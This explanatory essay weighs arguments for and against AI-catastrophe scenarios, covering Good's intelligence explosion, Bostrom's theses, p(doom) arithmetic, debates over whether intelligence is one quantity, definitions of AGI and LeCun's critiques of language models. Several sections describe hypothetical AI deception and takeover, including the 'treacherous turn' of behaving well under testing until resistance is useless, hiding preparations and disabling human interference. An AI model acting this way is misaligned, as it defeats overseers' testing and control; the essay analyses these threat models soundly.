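# The case against AI superintelligence and AGI-catastrophe scenarios, and the dispute over whether current systems are on track for general intelligence

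## The catastrophe argument and the points at which critics reject it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. Some researchers and company leaders expect the methods behind today's chatbots to lead to AGI, and AGI to lead to superintelligence, which they think could lead to a catastrophe in which humans lose control of their future. Critics reject this argument, but they disagree considerably about which step is wrong.

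AGI and superintelligence are both loosely defined terms. Definitions of AGI differ over which tasks count and how well a system must perform them, and the journalist Jesse Singal concedes in *Will AI Kill You?* that superintelligence has no precise definition either. When he was writing, in autumn 2026, the dispute had spread from specialist forums to the newspapers, and so had the insiders' habit of exchanging "p(doom)" figures, personal estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

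### Language models, reinforcement learning and agents

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters) that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the fragment that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. To produce text, the model picks a fragment at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

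In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to language models after the text-prediction stage, for instance on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Much of the worry about the goals AI systems might acquire concerns this kind of training, because it rewards results and can leave the method unspecified.

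An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Typically, a language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the core of the catastrophe argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; some citations give 1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought people would not need to invent anything else after that, provided the machine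 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's paper opens with a case for building the machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The only hint of danger is in the proviso about docility, which he did not develop in that passage. Later writers developed the danger further. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion and treats it as a threat. They wrote it for an institute whose purpose was to reduce the risk of the resulting catastrophe.

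The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a reconstruction on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), his case rests on three theses:

- The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every rival, simply by being first.
- Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
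- Very different final goals make some of the same intermediate steps useful, and acquiring resources is one of them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

Human bodies also consist of usable atoms, and people depend on local resources to survive. Together with the earlier premises, this implies that the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone. That conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests, because Bostrom repeatedly qualifies it with "may" and "could easily". In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline diagram of the book's arguments, Betz (2017) gives the central thesis as that catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only a serious possibility.

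The obvious reply is that engineers would test such a system in a confined setting before releasing it. Bostrom answers with the "treacherous turn", in which a system with hostile aims and enough foresight would behave well during testing so that it would be released, and would reveal its aims only once resistance was useless. Philosophical Disquisitions points out a drawback of this answer. If it is right, no amount of reassuring evidence could settle whether a system is safe, and a dangerous system might already exist and be hiding.

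Bayesian statistics, I. J. Good's own field, helps show how much the possibility of a treacherous turn weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose a harmless system always passes the test and a hostile one passes half the time. A pass then halves the odds that the system is hostile. If hostile systems would also pass every time, a pass carries no information. The treacherous turn therefore defeats testing completely only for systems that conceal perfectly. Testing still provides some evidence about systems that conceal less well, but how much depends on facts about actual systems, which a thought experiment can't establish.

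Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further than Bostrom, who treated catastrophe as a plausible default. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Soares attached the same qualification in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, so the claim leaves room for people who know far more to build a safe machine. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's companion website, argues that a superintelligence would have reason to remove humans' ability to interfere with it, to hide its preparations until it had done so, and to stop anyone, including its own developer, from building a competitor.

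Speed used to be central to the catastrophe argument. *Foom & Doom 1* summarises the older scenario, in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Many people who now fear a catastrophe expect something slower and far more expensive. The argument still applies in that case, because it requires AI capabilities to outpace human control, but not to do so suddenly or in a small project.

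### Five premises

Put together and brought up to date, the catastrophe argument runs as follows.

1. Current methods, suitably extended, reach general intelligence.
2. AI systems that do AI research then carry capability far beyond the human level.
3. Such systems have aims that conflict with ours.
4. Their capability lets them gain power in the real world.
5. Institutions (companies, governments, courts, armies) do not stop them.

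If all five premises hold, humans lose control. I. J. Good supplied premise 2. Bostrom's theses about goals and resources support premise 3, and his concept of a decisive strategic advantage supports premise 4. The treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control, bears on premise 5, because institutions are unlikely to stop a system that passes their tests.

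Premise 1 is new. Betz's diagram shows that Bostrom's argument relied on several possible technological paths to superintelligence, so the failure of any one path would not refute it. Today's argument is about a particular technology that companies are already building, which makes it more urgent and easier to attack.

### Critics who reject different premises

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer formerly at Meta, disputes premise 1. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Scaling large language models (LLMs) means adding computing power, data and parameters. In January 2026, NYU (2026) publicised a newspaper interview in which he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end" and urged a shift to designs that better understand the physical world.

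The philosopher David Thorstad questions premise 2, doubting that self-improvement would accelerate in the way Good assumed. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects premise 3, arguing that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute premises 4 and 5. They argue that power depends on what people and organisations let a system do, and that technologies spread slowly enough for institutions to respond.

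These critics reject the argument for different reasons, so it is a mistake to count them as supporters of one position. Someone who accepts Pinker's objection can expect AGI next year and still not fear a catastrophe. LeCun's objection leaves open whether a different kind of machine would be dangerous. Defenders of the argument also make a mistake when they answer LeCun with points about machine motives.

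A few critics reject all five premises. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces the argument from Good through Bostrom to the works of 2025, among which he counts the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. He reports that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment (a system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend). His record stops in November 2025, and the field changes quickly. Good's explosion also begins only once machines can do the research themselves, so both sides would predict its absence before then. El Louadi further argues that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance and concentrated corporate power. He may well be right about the politics, but this has no bearing on whether any of the premises is true.

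Rejecting premise 1 is less reassuring than people often think. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say, in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, that it is unclear whether language models will. They discuss language models because those are what currently works, but their warning is about superintelligence however it arrives. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise thinks the field has moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research, yet he co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about because language models cannot reach superintelligence must also assume that whatever replaces them is far off.

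Scott Alexander disputes that addition in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. He lists the landmarks on the way to present systems: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind language models in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and extended step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last three gaps are seven, five and two years. This shows that a new paradigm need not be decades away. But it is poor evidence that the next one is close, because recent advances look more like landmarks than older ones of the same size, and the gap before 2010 was 43 years.

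### Multiplying the probabilities

A simple way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to assign a probability to each of the five premises and multiply. If someone finds each premise a little more likely than not, and gives each 60%, the product is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. A person who leans towards every premise would then seem obliged to think the catastrophe unlikely.

The arithmetic is correct, but the probabilities used are probably wrong. The correct method is to multiply the probability of premise 1 by the probability of premise 2 *given that premise 1 is true*, then by the probability of premise 3 given both, and so on. These conditional probabilities can differ greatly from the ones a person gives when considering each premise alone.

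An example with invented numbers shows by how much. It assumes that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In one, machine capability grows faster than human understanding, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true. In the other, human understanding keeps up, and each premise has a 30% chance. Within each world, the premises are independent.

| Premise | Capability outruns understanding | People keep up | Average | Given the earlier premises |
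|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General intelligence | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2. Self-improvement | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| 3. Conflicting aims | 90% | 30% | 60% | 84% |
| 4. Real-world power | 90% | 30% | 60% | 88% |
| 5. Institutions fail | 90% | 30% | 60% | 89% |
| All five | 59% | 0.2% | 7.8% if multiplied | 30% |

Each premise still has a 60% chance when taken alone, but the probability of all five is about 30%, nearly four times the 8% obtained by multiplying their separate chances. Each premise that comes true is evidence that we live in the worse world, which makes the next more likely. Defenders of the argument call the error of multiplying the separate chances the multiple-stage fallacy. They add that people avoid extreme probabilities and few will assign 98% to a step even when it is warranted, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look improbable.

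But correlation can also lower the total. If machines made early and visible grabs for power, governments might react much more forcefully than they would have otherwise. Lowering the last conditional figure from 89% to 40% for this reason reduces the total from 30% to about 13%. Which effect is larger is a factual question about how institutions behave after a scare, and the mathematics can't settle it.

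The other problem is that the five premises are together sufficient for a catastrophe, but not all of them are necessary. Even with perfect inputs, the product is the probability of only one route, and the total probability is at least as high. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes a route that doesn't require premise 2. He assumes a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so whoever can afford to train one can run a great many copies. If the copies coordinated, they could outnumber humans and have more resources.

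Luuk (2026), a sceptic about rapid takeover, breaks it into six conditions in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*: a superintelligent agent exists; it has the knowledge it needs, or lacks it; if it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly; it turns knowledge into control quickly; knowledge and control together suffice for catastrophe; and it misuses them quickly. An agent that already has the knowledge can skip the third condition, so multiplying the probabilities of all six counts an obstacle that may not exist. Luuk also observes that a system with decisive authority can do enormous damage with little intelligence, which bypasses both premise 1 and premise 2.

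Suppose our original estimator keeps the 7.8% but thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by some other route if the five-premise chain fails. The total becomes 0.078 + 0.922 × 0.10, or about 17%. But adding routes can also be misused to inflate the estimate. Ten speculative routes at 5% each, treated as independent, give about a 40% chance of catastrophe, even though each is unlikely and several may be duplicates. Because sceptics can lower the total by splitting a route into more steps and pessimists can raise it by listing more routes, a p(doom) figure means little until the person giving it says which premises it rests on and what else would have to be true.

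## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

Premise 2 of the catastrophe argument, that machines will go far beyond the human level, makes sense only if we can rank minds from less to more intelligent. Steven Pinker doubts that we can. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the tasks.

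### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI risk. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates a spectator sport that reduces a complex issue to two sides and rewards zingers. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, partly because he thinks they confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. According to the Chinese technology site IThome, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

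Alexander answered with his own open letter, which quotes Pinker's argument about intelligence in full. Pinker argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker replied again on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the satirist Robbins (2026) pointed out that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. She reduced their remaining disagreement to the question "Smarter at what?"

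Alexander uses "intelligent" in its ordinary sense. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point GPT models will become more intelligent than humans. He thinks his argument doesn't need a more philosophical definition of intelligence.

Alexander also has a better forecasting record than Pinker. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would answer correctly, and Pinker guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker observed that models at the time couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Later models solved both kinds of problem easily.

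This is a good reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts, but a much weaker one to reject his account of intelligence. Someone can believe that minds are collections of separate mechanisms and still expect all of them to improve. Alexander's other point is harder to answer. He accepts that progress will eventually flatten out, but says nobody has given a compelling reason why that should happen just short of the human level.

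### What a general factor shows

Alexander's first evidence that we can rank minds is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. A single number, the general factor or *g*, therefore summarises much of how they differ. In human test batteries it usually accounts for a little under half of the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. Pinker has written about this pattern himself.

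Alexander extends the idea to other animals. He reports that psychologists have found a similar factor in rats, that Reader, Hager and Laland found one across primates, and that newer work compares all kinds of animals. He suggests that animal intelligence may depend on little more than the number of neurons. But a species that ranks higher overall can still be worse at some tasks. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides thousands of pine seeds and finds many of them months later, which few people could do.

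For machines, Alexander relies on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which analysed the benchmark scores of about a hundred public language models. He says one factor explains about 80% of the variance in their scores, on benchmarks from grammar to software engineering.

If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the largest factor explains a share of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance in scores. With ten tests, a share of 80% requires a correlation of about 0.78 between each pair, which is very high. The 80% is an average across the tests, and the share for any particular test can be well above or below it. Even when the general factor explains 80% of the variance in a test, the typical error in predicting that test from the factor is √0.2, or about 45% of the original spread.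 Knowing a model's general score therefore removes a bit more than half of the uncertainty about how it will do on such a test.

A large general factor can arise without a single underlying ability called intelligence, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed for human tests in 1916. Suppose a mind consists of 100 independent mechanisms, and each test draws on 80 of them at random. Two tests will then share 64 mechanisms on average, so their scores will correlate at 64/80, or 0.8. Ten such tests produce a general factor that explains 82% of the variance, even though this mind has no general ability. Pinker's claim about the mechanisms and Alexander's claim about the scores can therefore both be right.

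Abilities can also correlate because they share a cause. In a school with pupils from five to eighteen, height, vocabulary and skill at long division correlate strongly because they all grow with age. Language models differ enormously in the computing power and data used to train them, so anything that improves with those inputs will correlate across models. Alexander could accept this, since he explains machine intelligence as depending on parameters and training data. His forecast doesn't require a single inner faculty if more computing power improves everything.

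His forecast does need the pattern to hold for abilities that nobody has tested. Ruan and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that they could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents from their scores on simpler tests that involved no agent work. The agent tasks went beyond the original tests, but they were still computer tasks with results that a program could score. Running a company or a laboratory for a year differs from these tasks much more than they differ from the simpler tests.

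Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If all the models score zero on tests of some ability, those scores don't vary, so they contribute nothing to the general factor. The models could then fit the one-factor pattern closely while all lacking that ability.

A factor also does not supply a unit of measurement. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in Notes from the Circus, Mike Brock criticizes the practice of placing models on a scale of school grades, with GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a clever high-school pupil. He argues that this assumes a single dimension with meaningful distances along it, which nobody has established. He is right about the distances. A ranking can show that one model is better than another, but not that the next improvement will be as large as the last or that a machine is twice as intelligent as a person. Alexander's basic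 argument needs only a ranking, but drawing a straight line through the grade levels also requires meaningful distances between them.

### Cruise ships and snakes

Alexander also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. It purports to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't a single quantity. A snake can be longer than a person but only a few inches tall, and a bubble can have a large surface but contain almost nothing. A cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a human, and Alexander concludes that words like "bigger" and "smarter" are unclear in marginal cases but usable in extreme ones.

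The joke is a good reply to anyone who says that "more intelligent than humans" could *never* mean anything. A cruise ship exceeds a person in length, height, width, weight and volume, so it is larger whichever of these we care about most. In the same way, a machine that beat people at every cognitive task would be more intelligent on any reasonable definition.

But the joke doesn't show that machines will become like the ship in this respect. Today's systems are more like the snake, far ahead of us on some dimensions and behind on others, and whether we call them more intelligent depends on how we weight each one. Alexander accepts this and calls the unevenness "spikiness", but he argues that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually pass humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. That follows only if every ability keeps rising, because the average can rise for a long time while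 one ability stays at zero.

The catastrophe argument may not require intelligence to be a single quantity. A system that could do AI research, break into computers and persuade people better than humans can might be extremely dangerous even if it were bad at judging wine or raising children. Pinker is right to ask "smarter at what?", but the answer could be the tasks that determine who has power. Conversely, a machine could beat people at nearly everything but lack one ability it would need to take over.

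### How much observation limits intelligence

Pinker also objects that no amount of intelligence can replace evidence about the world. The Korea Times opinion piece *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) develops this idea. AI has done best at coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which have plenty of training data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. It does worse where results arrive slowly or are hard to read, as in curing cancer. The article compares the Wright brothers, who constantly corrected their designs, with Samuel Langley, whose aircraft crashed despite $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful.

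Waiting for experimental results can put a hard limit on how much intelligence speeds up research. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, and six of them are spent waiting to see what happens to patients. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, so even infinite intelligence would make the work less than twice as fast. The machine might find a way to learn more from each trial or do without some of them, but then the limit depends on how much evidence the problem requires. That varies by problem, and pure mathematics, for example, requires almost no experiments.

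This is a strong objection to omniscience, but it is less effective against the catastrophe argument. Humans also depend on observation, so a machine would need only to learn more than they do from the same evidence, or to gather evidence faster. Whether that would be enough for a takeover depends on which facts a takeover requires and how long they take to discover.

### Three definitions of AGI

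Brock mentions that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence and found no two that fully agreed. Definitions of AGI differ too.

OpenAI's charter, as Brock quotes it, defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that value depends on demand, which can change while the system stays the same. A rival that gave away an equally good product would wipe out the profits without making OpenAI's system any less capable. This objection is decisive against the profit test but weaker against the charter, which compares performance at work and uses economic value only to select which work counts.

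*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human cognitive abilities, to score AI systems in ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
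|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Processing speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but scores in three of the ten domains did not change, which is a problem for Alexander's argument about spikiness. But reasoning rose from zero to seven and auditory processing from zero to six, so a zero in one generation is poor evidence of a permanent barrier. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

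Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage still gets nine points for speed, although he doubts that we should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new between sessions. Changing the weights wouldn't affect which systems reach 100%, because that requires full marks in all ten domains, but his objection does affect how we interpret lower scores. GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to AGI, since the missing points could be much harder to earn than the others. If we multiplied the domain scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero.

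François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Roughly, a system scores higher for becoming good at tasks very different from those it has met before, and lower the more it relied on practice and on knowledge its designers built in. If two players become equally good at an unfamiliar game, but one needs ten attempts and the other ten thousand, Chollet's measure rates the first far higher. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of efficiency. His definition sets no pass mark for AGI, but a natural one is learning as efficiently as a person across the range of things people can learn.

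### How one system can pass and fail

A hypothetical system outperforms people at 90% of desk work, measured by wages, but does no physical work. It scores full marks in the nine psychometric domains other than memory storage. Its model can't store new memories, so its owner's software keeps notes and feeds them back to it. To learn an unfamiliar kind of task, it needs thousands of examples, while a person needs a few.

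If desk work accounts for 60% of all wages, the system outperforms people at 54% of economically valuable work and meets the economic definition, provided that it works autonomously. If desk work accounts for only 50%, the same system outperforms people at 45% and fails. It also fails the psychometric definition, with a score of 90%. It fails on Chollet's measure because it learns too inefficiently, and its high marks for reasoning don't help there because a system can earn them through long practice on similar puzzles.

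A quick learner with little knowledge could get the opposite results. It might pick up any new game or tool as fast as a bright teenager but know nothing about law, medicine or accounting. It would score highly on Chollet's measure but would not meet the other two definitions until it had studied those fields.

When a model relies on software that keeps notes, it is also harder to say where the system ends. An opinion piece on the South African technology site ITWeb asks whether the intelligence people praise lies in the model alone or in the model together with the data, software and human staff around it. The distinction matters little to an employer, but it matters to a psychologist testing the model, because relying on a notebook is different from remembering.

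Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, observes that the psychometric one leaves out autonomous agency, and doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system that answered every question very well but never completed a project on its own might therefore meet the psychometric definition and fail OpenAI's.

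None of these definitions directly measures the abilities that the catastrophe argument depends on. Our imagined office worker might be excellent at AI research and at breaking into computers, and then its failure to meet two of the definitions would offer little reassurance.

Real systems remained uneven in late 2026. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, unsolved since 1859. The same issue called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. These are one user's impressions, but they suggest that new models do not always improve in every way.

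### Who says AGI has arrived

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared in early September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, he cited as evidence the rapid progress of OpenAI's models over four years. He also credited Nvidia's hardware. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents.

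Huang gave no definition, and his evidence doesn't satisfy any of the three definitions above. Fast progress shows that a system has improved, but not that it outperforms people at most valuable work or matches a well-educated adult in ten domains. The size of the training run indicates how much went into Astra, which on Chollet's measure would, if anything, count against it. Huang also has a financial interest in the claim, because he sells the processors.

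Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the AGI era is now beginning, and that people may date it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. His claim is hard to test against any definition because it fits all three models equally well. Gary Marcus complained that declaring victory without a definition "simply muddies the waters", and offered a ten-point definition, of which he thinks Astra meets one or two points. Readers can check Astra against his list, although he was free to make the criteria as demanding as he liked.

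The claim also has supporters outside the chip industry. In the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk says that Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, has at times argued that something like AGI may already exist. Kaplan nevertheless thinks AI is about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land tomorrow and decide to do it.

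## Arguments that language models cannot become generally intelligent

Several well-known researchers think language models will never meet a reasonable definition of AGI, however much their test scores improve. They argue that a system that learns by predicting human text will always lack something that general intelligence requires, though they disagree about what is missing and what to build instead. If any of them is right, premise 1 of the catastrophe argument is weaker. How much weaker depends on how far developers can extend the method before it becomes a different one.

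### Accumulating errors

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is a calculation. Language models are autoregressive, meaning each fragment they write depends on the earlier ones. If every fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of *n* fragments is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from his slides. In a Twitter thread, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reposts, LeCun accepted that training can make *e* smaller, but he thought developers could eliminate the problem only by making the models non-autoregressive.

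With an error rate of 1% per step, an answer of 100 steps is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. The chance of success halves roughly every 70 steps. If the error rate is cut to 0.1%, it halves roughly every 700 steps, but still falls towards zero as answers get longer.

Nobody disputes the algebra of the error-compounding argument, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of each other, and a model never recovers from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Dropping that assumption can change the result a lot. If a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps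 in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 50% of the 1,000-step tasks.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) drops the assumption of a constant error rate. It divides an answer into a few key fragments, on which the rest depends, and many easy ones. In an invented example, if 20 of 1,000 fragments are key and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, while each of the others has a 0.001% chance, the whole answer is correct about 81% of the time.

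The argument, however, depends on the assumption that errors are permanent. If a model catches and repairs 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the model completes a 1,000-step task about 61% of the time.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
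| 95% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

This kind of repair only postpones the decline, because errors that the model misses the first time stay in the answer. The decline stops if the model can still find old errors later. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step while it is on track, and a 10% chance of recovering at each step after it has gone wrong. In the long run, errors and recoveries balance when the model is on track ten-elevenths of the time, so its chance of being right when it stops is about 91%, whether it has taken 1,000 steps or a million. Miranda proposes testing whether models that work with a proof checker behave more like this example than like LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

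A program or proof only has to be correct when it is finished, so errors can be fixed at any point before then. An agent that transfers money or deletes files may not be able to undo a mistake, so LeCun's assumption is much closer to the truth for such actions.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) revives the compounding argument in more formal terms. It assumes that adding text to two sequences never brings them closer together, so later text can't undo an earlier error. But that is the point in dispute. A model that writes "the answer is 12" and then "no, I forgot to carry, it is 14" has corrected its answer.

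Models do not reliably correct their own errors, though. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes how they correct an error when someone else appears to have made it but miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often find the error but did not do so unprompted. A repair rate of 95% therefore depends on the task and the setup.

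LeCun's supporters have another version of the argument that does not need the formula. A commenter quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a language model learns from text written by people, but has to continue text written partly by itself. In a chess commentary, it may write that White has lost a queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has few examples of how to continue. It carries on as if the mistake were true and drifts further from sensible play. Self-driving cars trained only on perfect driving have the same problem, because their training data contains no examples of how to recover after drifting to the edge of the road.

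The commenter thought the cure would be a collection of model errors with corrections, many times larger than the internet, which nobody would ever write. Nobody has to write it, because reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, including those that go wrong and then recover. This is a good reply wherever a program or person can score the result. LeCun still says, in a January 2026 New York Times interview quoted by New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), that mistakes pile up like cars after a highway collision. That fairly describes a difficulty with long tasks, but the formula does not establish a limit on what language models can do.

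### Text and the physical world

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information about the world. He made it in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, which the technology site The Decoder reported. A large language model may train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. By the age of four, a child has received a similar amount of data, about 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes alone. Yet within months children understand that objects fall and still exist when out of sight, while no robot can clear the dinner table.

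The Decoder gives the capacity of the optic nerve as 20 megabytes a second, but at that rate a child would receive 10¹⁴ bytes in about four months of waking life, so one of the figures must be wrong by roughly a factor of ten. A bigger problem with the comparison is that bytes don't measure useful information. Each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before, and software can compress video a hundredfold with little visible loss, but ordinary text only a few times. Children born blind also become generally intelligent, though they receive nothing through the optic nerve. LeCun could answer that they still touch things, move around and notice what happens. His argument may be better put as the claim that what matters is contact with the world, and that text contains only other people's reports of it.

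He also thinks the method behind language models can't simply be extended from text to video. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments can give each one a probability. But even an image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so a model can't list a probability for each. A page of text also has too many possible versions to list, and language models handle that by predicting one fragment at a time, so the number of versions alone doesn't rule out prediction. LeCun's better argument is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant. A model that tries to predict every leaf on a tree uses its capacity on leaves instead of on learning that the car in front of the tree is about to turn.

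His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network summarizes what a camera sees now as a short list of numbers. A second network predicts the summary of a later scene, taking into account any action, such as pushing a cup. Training compares the predicted summary with the summary of what actually happened, so no part of the system has to draw details such as the leaves. The designers must also stop the first network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction easy but useless. A robot with such a model could predict where several sequences of actions lead and choose the best.

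LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop this approach. Brown University (2026) reported in April that the company had raised over $1 billion. The funding suggests that investors take him seriously, but it is weak evidence of whether the method works. A convincing result would be a robot that clears tables it has never seen, after far less training than a language-model system would need.

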